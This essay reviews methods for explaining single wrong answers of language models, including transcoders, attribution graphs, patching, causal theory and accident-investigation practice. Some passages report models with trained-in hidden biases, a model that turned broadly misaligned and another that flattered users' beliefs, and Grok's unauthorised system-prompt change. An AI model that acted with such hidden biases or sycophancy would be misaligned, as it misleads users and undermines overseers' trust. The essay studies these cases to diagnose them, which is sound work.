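Single neurons rarely help with this, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to split the model's activations into units with clearer meanings. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the standard design, which turns an activation h into a longer list z and then tries to rebuild the original:

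z = f(W₁h + b₁)

h̃ = W₂z + b₂

The function f keeps every entry of z at 0 or above. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b so that h̃ stays close to h while most entries of z are 0. Each entry of z is called a *feature*. There are often at least 32 times as many features as numbers in h, so each can specialise. A person or another language model labels each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

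A network that rebuilds its own input in this way is a *sparse autoencoder*. A *transcoder* has the same design but predicts the output of an MLP from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP.

Wu and Barez used sparse autoencoders to label one of their circuits. GPT-2 small is more likely to continue "The doctor said that" with "he" than with "she", and a circuit of only 100 edges reproduced this preference with an NDF above 0.9. Features for medicine and for women appeared in the circuit's early layers, and features for men became prominent in the middle layers. Some late components had only male labelled features, but none had only female ones.

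They then tested whether circuits with a higher NDF identified more useful features. For 32 prompts with a strong gender bias, they switched off the gender features in the best and the worst of ten circuits. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and by 0.23 for the worst. In probabilities, the bias fell by only 0.063 for the best circuits, from an average of 0.542. The features were therefore causes of the bias, but switching them off left most of it in place.

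### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic's method starts with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder has an average of about 235 active features per token.

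Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. The original had predicted the right token on all the test prompts, so this figure doesn't show how well the copy reproduces mistakes. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

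To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy so that it gives exactly the original output on that prompt. They measure the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as an *error node*. They also freeze the attention weights, and the divisors that rescale each layer's input, at their values from the original run. The corrected copy is called the *local replacement model*. Because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, the matching output is not evidence that the explanation is right.

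With these quantities frozen, the direct effects of features on one another simply add up. If a(s) is the activation of feature s and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to feature t, then the edge from s to t has the value

a(s) × w(s→t)

The sum of the edges into a feature determines whether it becomes active and how strongly. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an investigator who traces an answer back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

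A short prompt can produce millions of edges. An automatic procedure removes the less influential ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20 percent. Researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

On the toy network's failing run, the graph would have an edge of +2 from A to D and an edge of −1 from R to D. It would show that A carried the cue, which ordinary patching into that run misses. It would leave out B, because attribution graphs show only active features.

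### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers check its predictions by intervening on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

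Hanna and colleagues repeated this test on Gemma-2 2B using circuit-tracer, a free software library that draws attribution graphs for open models. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1 to 8.7 percent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30.3 percent. This is convincing evidence that the features represent states and can affect the answer. But a feature's activation is never negative in an ordinary run, so multiplying it by −4 tests the model under conditions it never produces by itself.

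Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. They used a graph to estimate how strongly one feature influenced another, then switched off the first feature in the original model and measured the change in the second. The estimates ranked the effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the corrected copy and the original model still responded similarly. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

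Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. When the method works, the researchers can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it may take longer. Their published cases are a selection of successes, so they show that the method can explain an answer but don't establish that it will work on another.

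The failures follow from how the method works. When a user asked Haiku, in garbled spelling, to write password-stealing software, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused. Frozen attention is a more general problem, because the graph takes as given where the model attends. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the crucial step was the choice of where to attend.

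The Eiffel Tower error would probably cause the same difficulty, since it depends on attention. A graph could show a Chicago feature at the earlier position raising the score of "Chicago", but it would not show why the heads attended to that position. Query circuits are more promising here because their edges include the inputs that determine a head's attention.

### A paper that Karpathy did not write

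In Anthropic's best-known traced error, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy." Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, did not co-write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less widely known member of their team, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

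They had already found a likely mechanism by comparing two simpler questions. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that respond to any conversation with a user activate this group, so declining to answer appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. For the same question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

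Inactive features don't appear in an ordinary attribution graph, so a graph of the Jordan answer alone would have omitted the "can't answer" group of features. The researchers knew to look for it only because it was active in the run on the contrast prompt, about Batkin.

They tested the account in both directions:

- On the Batkin question, activating the known-answer features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.
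- On the Jordan question, suppressing those features sometimes made it express uncertainty.
- Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make it decline, contrary to what the account suggested.

In the Karpathy run, several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to answer. The proposed explanation is that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed its default of declining even though it couldn't correctly name one of his papers.

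This does explain a single output, because the interventions changed that answer. But the foil was an admission of ignorance rather than a true answer, so the account explains why Haiku gave *some* title. The only explanation for this particular title is the general remark that a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features they found are only part of the explanation.

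Another of their cases shows why a graph needs an intervention test. They examined a model that its developers had deliberately trained to recommend chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features representing this trained bias contributed only weakly, less than several other pathways. Yet suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". Their small contribution was enough to decide the answer, and someone who reported only the strongest edges would have missed it.

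### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

An earlier attempt to trace single errors used ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce released an interface that groups the active neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by topic and lets users switch groups off. The neuron labels come from a database that *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. A language model wrote a description of every neuron, and on automated measures these descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

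Transluce's demonstration used a mistake that many models made at the time, saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The active groups included neurons for the attacks of 11 September and for Bible verses. The Bible neurons may explain the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off these groups, the model answered correctly.

A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the laboratory's founders, used the same tool on another error. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", Llama answered zero. The active groups included neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. Suppressing those neurons changed the model's answer to two, which is correct.

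Each case shows that one wrong answer depended on a group of neurons, but gives weaker support to the explanations about Bible verses and rupees. Neurons respond to many things, so the ones labelled "currency" might have affected the answer in some way unrelated to currency. An investigator would also need to know whether suppressing an unrelated group of the same size would have corrected the answer too. The letter count is a single user's anecdote, so it is best treated as an illustration of the method.

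### From one bad answer to many

OpenAI used a similar idea to investigate bad answers in bulk. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to behave badly on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one bad and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They collected another 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

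They scored each feature of a sparse autoencoder at each token of the prompt with a version of the attribution-patching formula:

score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction in the residual stream, a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The loss falls as the answer becomes more probable. The score estimates how much less probable the answer would become if the feature returned to its average level. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the acceptable answer's score from the bad answer's, and averaged the differences over all pairs.

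The same feature ranked first in both studies. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Artificially activating it in models without these problems increased general misbehaviour by 53 percent and unwarranted agreement by 40 percent, the largest effects of any feature they tested.

The formula applies to a single answer, and the researchers stress that it looks for features that *did* cause the answer, not ones that merely could have. But they averaged their results over dozens of pairs and tested the features by generating new answers, so the results explain a class of bad answers. The "provocative" feature may have played little part in any particular one of the 35.

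The score for one pair of answers can show which features made the bad answer more probable relative to the acceptable one. It cannot explain why the model gave the bad answer this time and the acceptable one another time, because both answers follow the same prompt and the two runs therefore share every activation that the method scores.

### Attributing the wrong answer the model actually gave

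Attribution patching usually measures support for the correct answer. When the model is wrong, it finds components that would have favoured the right answer instead of the ones that produced the error. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring support for the answer the model gave, right or wrong.

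They gave 13 open models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They also ran each problem with the signs reversed, such as 44 − 22 instead of 44 + 22. Suppose a model answers 68 to "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" and 20 to the version with "minus". The method measures which units made 68 more likely than 20 on the first prompt, even though both answers are wrong.

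The models' median accuracy was 87.4 percent on problems written in digits and much lower on problems written in words. For each model, de Varda and colleagues defined a numeric circuit as the 1 percent of MLP units with the highest average scores on the problems in digits. They then added up these units' scores on each problem in words and called the total *loading*. It measures how much the numeric circuit contributed to the model's answer to that problem.

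| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Models in which loading predicted correct answers | Median correlation | Variance due to loading, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Variance due to answer uncertainty, Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 12 of 13 | 0.38 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Spanish | 17.9 | 11 of 13 | 0.32 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 9 of 13 | 0.29 | 6.0 | 11.1 |

The models were almost always wrong when loading was low. They were more likely to be right when it was high but still often failed, presumably for other reasons. Directly patching the activations confirmed that the numeric circuit's causal involvement predicts whether a model solves a problem, so the finding doesn't depend on the gradient approximation.

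These correlations are modest, since a value of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in which problems a model solves. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted its mistakes at least as well, as the last two columns show. The method also leaves out every problem on which the model gave the same answer to both versions, so it cannot explain errors in which the model ignored the sign.

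The study scores each problem separately, but it explains a class of errors. According to the study, models often fail on arithmetic in words because they don't use the circuit that works for digits. If a wrong answer has low loading, an investigator could reasonably say that the numeric circuit was barely involved. That would help explain why the model didn't answer 66, but not why it answered 68.

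## The view that only classes of behaviour can be explained

On one view, interpretability can explain why a model tends to make a certain kind of mistake, but no method can explain a particular mistake, such as one wrong sum, except as an instance of that kind.

This view is easier to find in research habits than in explicit statements. Surveys of explainable AI distinguish *local* explanations of single predictions from *global* explanations of a whole model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to characterise whole systems, unlike methods that explain a model only in specific contexts.

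### Explanations and regularities

The philosophical case starts with Carl Hempel, who argued in the 1940s that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. One of his examples is a car radiator that cracked overnight. It was full of water, the cap was tight and the temperature fell below freezing. Water expands when it freezes, so anyone who knew all this could have predicted the crack, and would predict the same for any other radiator in those conditions. On Hempel's account, an explanation of one event therefore covers a class of events.

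The account accepts too many explanations, because a falling barometer and a law that storms follow falling barometers would count as explaining a storm. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), therefore required a generalisation to be *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. Pushing a barometer's needle down does not cause a storm, so the barometer generalisation fails under that intervention. A spring pulls harder the further someone stretches it, until it deforms. This generalisation holds under some interventions, so it can explain the pull even though it is not a universal law.

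By this standard, the word "Chicago" explains GPT-2's false answer only if changing the word would change the answer in a regular way. The same test applies to Transluce's account of why Llama said 9.11 was larger than 9.8. If neurons for Bible verses caused the mistake, Llama should be less likely to say that 9.311 is larger than 9.8, because no chapter of the Bible has 311 verses. Without predictions about such pairs, the account is hard to distinguish from a coincidence between a wrong answer and some active neurons.

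Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a similar position by treating explanation as compression. They take understanding a series of observations to mean having a shorter description from which one could reproduce them or predict new ones. They write that interpretability researchers want to explain how networks generalise. A single answer seems to leave nothing to compress, since "GPT-2 answered 'Chicago'" is shorter than any explanation of it.

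But the run that produced the answer is long. On a 20-token prompt, the residual stream of small GPT-2 takes 184,320 values over its 12 layers. A few sentences that let someone reconstruct the important values would greatly compress the run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations over some distribution of inputs. That definition allows the distribution to contain only one prompt.

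### Three levels of causal claim

A more technical argument comes from a position paper. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply a hierarchy due to Judea Pearl, which sorts causal questions into three levels:

- **Association.** Does A correlate with B? For example, do certain activations predict whether a model will refuse a request?
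- **Intervention.** Does changing A change B? Does setting those activations to a new value change how often the model refuses?
- **Counterfactual.** For this input, would changing A have changed B? On one prompt where the model gave harmful help, what change would have made it refuse?

Evidence from one level does not justify claims at a higher one. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) constructs a pair of models like this. In one, the drug helps people without a certain gene and harms people with it. Both models predict the same results for every observation and experiment, and differ only in what would have happened to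 a particular patient.

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the second level. In their analysis, a patching experiment establishes that the average output over a set of prompts changes when the researcher sets some components S to new values. Researchers often go on to say that the model needed S, which is a claim about a specific input x₀:

output on x₀ with S removed ≠ actual output on x₀

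To support that, they argue, a researcher needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed when S changes.

They illustrate the gap with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have answered "Rome" if its fifth layer had taken the activations it takes on "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use the observed run to work out any hidden factors that helped determine the result.
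2. **Action.** Set the fifth layer to its Colosseum value.
3. **Prediction.** Compute the rest, keeping the hidden factors as they were.

According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary patching performs the second step but lacks the structural model needed for the other two. Most counterfactual claims in interpretability are therefore claims about interventions, worded as counterfactuals. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

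The paper doesn't deny that single outputs have explanations. It grants that a successful counterfactual analysis would justify a claim about one run, and denies only that the claim would extend to other inputs. It calls such guarantees exceptionally difficult to obtain, and says it is an open question when patching a transformer gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

### What averaging is good for

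Averaging over prompts also has the practical advantage of reducing noise. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out how precise the average is. Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random and gives each a patching score between 0 and 1. With 95 percent confidence, the true average lies within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the measured one. That is 0.04 for 1,000 prompts and 0.14 for 100. For one prompt it is 1.36, which is wider than the whole scale, so a single score gives almost no information about the average.

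Researchers can trust even a strange result if they test enough prompts, because a single pair of prompts can't show whether the result is typical. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) patched attention heads in 1,000 pairs of prompts. Patching the 26 heads of a known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 ± 0.14, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68 ± 0.15.

A circuit found on too few examples may also fit incidental features of those examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that the discovered circuit can change with the set of examples, and questions whether it captures the intended concept or only cues peculiar to that set. This risk may be greatest for a circuit found on a single prompt, since that is the smallest possible set.

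Engineers also care about classes of behaviour, because to repair a model they need to know which other prompts will fail for the same reason. A developer could correct the Eiffel Tower error by adding a rule that returns "Paris" for that exact text, but nobody would call the model repaired. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to models' stored facts that stopped working when the prompt was paraphrased.

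Developers still need to examine the single case. The Eiffel Tower prompt belongs to many classes, including prompts with a negated false answer, prompts that name a landmark twice and prompts about French cities. Before choosing which class to repair, a developer has to find out which of these features mattered in this failure.

### One input or every input

In complexity theory, the choice between explaining one output and explaining a class of behaviour has a precise form. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies multi-layer perceptrons, which also serve as the MLP blocks in transformers. Let M(x) be the network's output on input x, and C(x) the output of a circuit C on x when the rest of the network is removed.

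- C is *locally sufficient* for x if C(x) = M(x).
- C is *globally sufficient* if C(x) = M(x) for every possible input x.

The search problem is to decide whether a sufficient circuit exists within given limits on size. For one input, this is NP-complete, so finding a circuit may take very long, but checking a proposed one takes a single run. For all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, like finding causes under Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition. Even checking a proposed circuit is then hard, because it must agree with the network on every input. If each input consists of 30 yes-or-no values, there are more than a billion possible inputs. GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, so researchers who study a class test a sample and assume that the rest behaves the same way.

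These are worst-case results, and the search may be much easier in a particular trained network. Adolfi and colleagues also show that some less ambitious searches are fast, such as finding a circuit that reproduces a given output and contains at least one neuron that can't be removed without changing that output. This circuit may be far from the smallest.

A single case seems a better target than a class of behaviour if only complexity matters, but a circuit that is sufficient for one case can fail on others, as the toy network shows. Removing B and R leaves a circuit with D = 2A. On the failing prompt, this circuit gives D = 2 and the false answer, as the full network does, so it is locally sufficient. It also gives the true answer on both prompts without the cue. It fails only on the prompt with the cue and stronger recall, where it gives the false answer and the full network does not.

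The locally sufficient circuit leaves out recall (R), whose weakness was a but-for cause of the error. Recall pushed the model towards the true answer, but too weakly to change the output, so removing it made no difference. A globally sufficient circuit has to include R. This is strong evidence that reproducing one output is too easy a test, since a component that always produced "Chicago" would also pass. But one more prompt was enough to reveal the role of recall, and a contrastive explanation already includes a second prompt.

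### How wide is the class?

Anyone who explains an answer by its class has to decide which cases belong to that class. Sun's five groups of addition problems in Gemma-2-2B depend on such a choice.

Take a subtask, such as adding a two-digit number to an eight-digit one. Each connection e in the model gets the score

c(e) = average over the subtask of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L measures performance. Sun calls the full list of scores a *soft circuit*. Two soft circuits are *α-equivalent* if the rank correlation between their scores is at least α, and a model is *circuit stable* if the average correlation between subtasks stays above a chosen threshold.

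At α = 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one family. At 0.6, there are about five families, and as α approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own family. Researchers can therefore use the same measurements to support one explanation of addition or 64, depending on the α they choose.

Differences between circuits sometimes accompany differences in behaviour. Brackets do not change the correct answer to a logical expression containing only "not", "True" and "False". But when Sun added them, the accuracy of the small model phi-1.5 fell by 40 percent, and the model's soft circuits with and without brackets differed significantly. An average over both forms would not have quite matched the mechanism used for either. Membership of a class such as "addition problems" is therefore weak evidence about the cause of one wrong sum. This work does not establish that every prompt has its own circuit, because each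 soft circuit is an average over a subtask, and Sun divided the tasks into subtasks by hand.

### Running the same case twice

An intervention's effect on a single case is much easier to measure in a network than in a patient. A drug trial can estimate an average effect, but it cannot show what would have happened to one patient under the other treatment, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without an intervention, keeping everything else the same.

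A network also lacks the hidden factors that the abduction step infers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, defines a counterfactual by the same three steps, the first of which adjusts the causal model's noise variables to fit what was observed. Asiaee notes that a network has no such variables before a program samples a word. Abduction then means keeping the prompt, and prediction means running the remaining layers.

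*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that in Pearl's framework, researchers intervene in the world to learn about an unknown causal model, whereas a network's architecture and weights already are the causal model. The paper's experiments carry out all three steps by changing the input and passing it through the unchanged network. For a stated patch on a stated prompt, then, the rerun is the counterfactual, so it doesn't have to be inferred from an average.

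The position paper's argument is partly right, because the researcher must still specify what stays fixed. In the toy network, setting A to 0 on the failing run leaves D at 1 if the backup B can respond, and lowers it to −1 if B stays idle. Both results are exact answers to different questions. Averaging over prompts doesn't help, because B would take over on every prompt with the cue, and A's average but-for effect would also be zero.

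### An average of 0.5

Suppose a model gives false answers to 100 prompts. On each, the logit difference D between the false and the true answer is 2, and on the matching contrast prompt it is −1. A researcher patches one attention head from the contrast run into each failing run and records the share of this 3-point gap that the patch closes. Two quite different heads can close the same share on average.

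| | Head with half the effect everywhere | Head with the full effect on half the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 0.5 on all 100 prompts | 1 on 50 prompts, 0 on 50 |
| D after the patch | 0.5 on all 100 | −1 on 50, 2 on 50 |
| Average share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average D after the patch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False answers corrected | 0 | 50 |

If the program always picks the more probable answer, patching the first head never corrects an error, so that head is not a but-for cause of any of the 100 answers. The second head is a but-for cause of 50 answers and has no measured effect on the others. Someone who knows only the average cannot tell which of the two heads they are studying, let alone whether it mattered on a given prompt. More prompts wouldn't help. The simple confidence interval above depends only on n, so it has the same width in both columns.

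Real circuits show this pattern in a milder form. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about John and Mary. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the faithfulness scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and some prompts scored far above 100 percent or below zero. These extreme high and low scores partly cancelled out in the average.

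A defender of the class view can split the 100 prompts into two classes of 50 and look for a feature that separates them. This is a good research strategy and might reveal a cause that the average had hidden. But to sort the prompts, the researcher first has to patch each one and see whether its answer changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) likewise computes the effect of each head on each prompt before averaging over datasets to obtain an "average indirect effect". Researchers in a drug trial measure only the average effect, but the average for a network summarises results from single cases, so it can hardly be better founded than those results.

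### Which comes first

Some philosophers think causation in general works this way. In a 1971 lecture, *Causality and Determination*, Elizabeth Anscombe denied that a causal claim about one event must rest on a law. If someone falls ill with a contagious disease after a single contact with a person who has it, we conclude that they caught it from that person. But if they had asked a doctor after the contact whether they would fall ill, the doctor could only have said that they might.

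Nancy Cartwright went further in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), arguing that general causal claims depend on single causes. She discusses Hesslow's example of contraceptive pills, which can cause thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. The two effects might cancel out across a population, leaving the overall rate of thrombosis unchanged, but the pill could still have caused one woman's thrombosis. Similarly, a model component that produces some errors and prevents others could have an average effect of zero.

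Neither argument justifies testing only one prompt. Anscombe's patient relies on the general knowledge that the disease is contagious, even though no law says who will catch it. Most explanations of a model's answer also contain general terms. Suppose that patching a head from the prompt about "motion" changes "Chicago" to "Paris". The rerun shows that the false answer depended on that head's output, but not that the head was *copying the name of a city*, because the result would be the same if the head copied any capitalised word. An investigator can only tell which description is right by testing other prompts.

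Both sides could accept that much, but they disagree about what to conclude when other prompts give different results. Suppose the investigator replaces "Chicago" with "Boston", GPT-2 answers "Boston", and patching the same head makes no difference. Someone who thinks explanations need regularities will say that the investigator never knew why the model answered "Chicago", and had only found a change that happened to reverse it. Someone who puts single causes first will say that the head caused one error and something else caused the other, and will point out that the original patch still turns "Chicago" into "Paris" every time anyone runs it.

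## Incident investigation: what an explanation has to do

A developer who patches one attention head and turns "Chicago" back into "Paris" has found something that mattered to one answer. If a wrong answer has injured someone or cost them money, investigators also have to find something to change, and others have to be able to check their work. Accident investigators in aviation and the chemical industry have long explained single events for this purpose. Courts and regulators also decide what caused a single event, but their aims are partly different.

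### Probable causes and contributing factors

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. According to its guide *The Investigative Process*, investigators first gather facts from the site, flight logs, maintenance records and interviews. They then reconstruct the sequence of events, determine a *probable cause* and publish a report, usually aiming to finish within 12 to 24 months. Afterwards the board issues safety recommendations and tracks whether the recipients adopt them.

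In one case, a tug driver pushed a regional jet too far and its tail struck another jet. A colleague walking by the wing had signalled the driver to stop. The NTSB said the probable cause was the lack of communication between the two and the driver's failure to watch the colleague properly. It listed lightning near the airport as a *contributing factor* because the lightning was the reason the ground crew were not wearing headsets.

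The but-for test does not distinguish these two findings. If the crew had been wearing headsets, the colleague could have told the driver to stop. The board's distinction looks more like the normality ranking that Halpern and Hitchcock added to the theory of actual causes. People expect a driver to watch for signals but don't expect an airport to prevent lightning. An investigator more interested in what the airport could change might have put the missing headsets first.

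Investigators can also establish one step in an incident and leave another unexplained. After an aircraft came down in water, the NTSB attributed the accident to a total loss of engine power "for undetermined reasons". It added that the pilot had not extended the flaps, which made the impact worse.

Outside the United States, most countries follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adds that any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate from the investigation. The usual argument for this separation is that people withhold information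 that could be used to punish them. Separation also gives investigators less reason to choose a foil that shifts the blame.

An Annex 13 report covers immediate causes and deeper, systemic ones, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by the pilots' federation IFALPA. Some safety researchers think investigators still give the deeper causes too little attention.

### When every part works as designed

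In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Leveson (2026) uses the case in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* to argue that accidents often involve no broken part. Operators restarting the reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Liquid in a connected vessel then rose too high, and an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, although the valves and the automatic system were working as designed.

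The operators at Moerdijk added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and they did not respond to alarms. Leveson complains that most accident reports label such mistakes software and human "failures" and stop there. But nobody had trained the operators to start up the plant, they thought the alarms were normal, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.

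Leveson sorts causes into three levels:

1. *What* happened, such as the reaction and the explosion.
2. *Who* and *how*, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed a signal.
3. *Why* the organisation allowed those conditions, such as poor training or changes that nobody reviewed.

Correcting causes at the third level prevents the most harm because they contribute to many accidents, while events at the first level are usually unique to one. The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, on the investigation method based on Leveson's theory, warn of "root cause seduction". People who assume there is one root cause feel in control, but they tend to fix symptoms and have the same accident again.

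This is a good argument against stopping at the nearest cause, but causes at the third level are harder to test, because nobody can repeat the Moerdijk restart under better management. Leveson admits that some of the reasons for the poor management controls can only be guessed, because the original investigators did not ask the designers and managers why they made their decisions. With a language model, an investigator can often test the first two levels directly by rerunning the model with a different prompt or a patched component.

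### Three places to look

Wrong outputs can do more harm when a model acts as an *agent*, using tools such as a browser or an email account to carry out tasks. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt accident investigation to such cases and sort possible causes into three groups.

*System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation (the *system prompt*), and the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools (the *scaffolding*). *Contextual factors* are specific to one use, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handled the task, for example overlooking or misunderstanding an input, choosing a bad plan, or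 carrying out a good plan badly.

Ezell and colleagues define the errors in the last group by the agent's observable behaviour and do not assume a humanlike mind, although these errors sound like events inside the model. Saying that an agent "overlooked" a warning therefore describes the failure and suggests where to look next, but does not yet explain it.

### Seven tests for an explanation

These practices suggest seven tests for an explanation of a single false answer:

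1. Someone preserved the evidence before anyone changed the system.
2. The same model, given the same input, produces the false answer again, or does so at a known rate if the program samples.
3. The investigators removed the proposed cause, left everything else alone and checked whether the answer changed.
4. They identified at least one condition that a developer, a deployer (a business that puts the model to use) or a user can change.
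5. They predicted which other prompts would fail for the same reason, and tried some of them.
6. They stated which steps remain uncertain.
7. People outside the company can check the findings.

A patch that reverses the Eiffel Tower error would pass the third test, but it would not be enough to pass the fourth or fifth. Users cannot change an attention head, and a developer who disabled one might make other answers worse. In the toy network, switching off A would not correct the original error, because the backup B would take over.

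The first three tests concern the token-level cause and the fifth concerns a type, so the dispute about "Boston" matters less in practice. If the patch that turns "Chicago" into "Paris" has no effect when GPT-2 answers "Boston", an investigator can report that the head caused the first error and that repairing it would not prevent the second. Both facts are useful, whichever one counts as an explanation.

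### A cause outside the weights

Investigators have the more general objection that an explanation in terms of attention heads and features can describe the model accurately without identifying what someone ought to change. That may be a line in the system prompt, a document that a search tool retrieved, a faulty tool or a decision about training.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's explanation that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review.

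An attribution graph of one of those replies might well have shown features for South Africa raising the probability of the unwanted words. But the staff who had to stop the replies needed to know that someone had added an instruction, and the managers needed to know how it had escaped review. Using the day before as the foil also points to the added instruction. If only the prompt had changed, the weights were the same on both days and cannot explain why Grok raised the subject that day and not the day before.

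The evidence comes from the company. Users could see the strange replies but could not run the same model with the old and new prompts to confirm the cause. The case therefore does well on the fourth test and poorly on the seventh.

Tools can cause errors in the same way. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a user's orders before giving advice. When the order system rejects further requests because it has received too many, the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who examined only the model's activations could miss the rejected request, which is what needs fixing.

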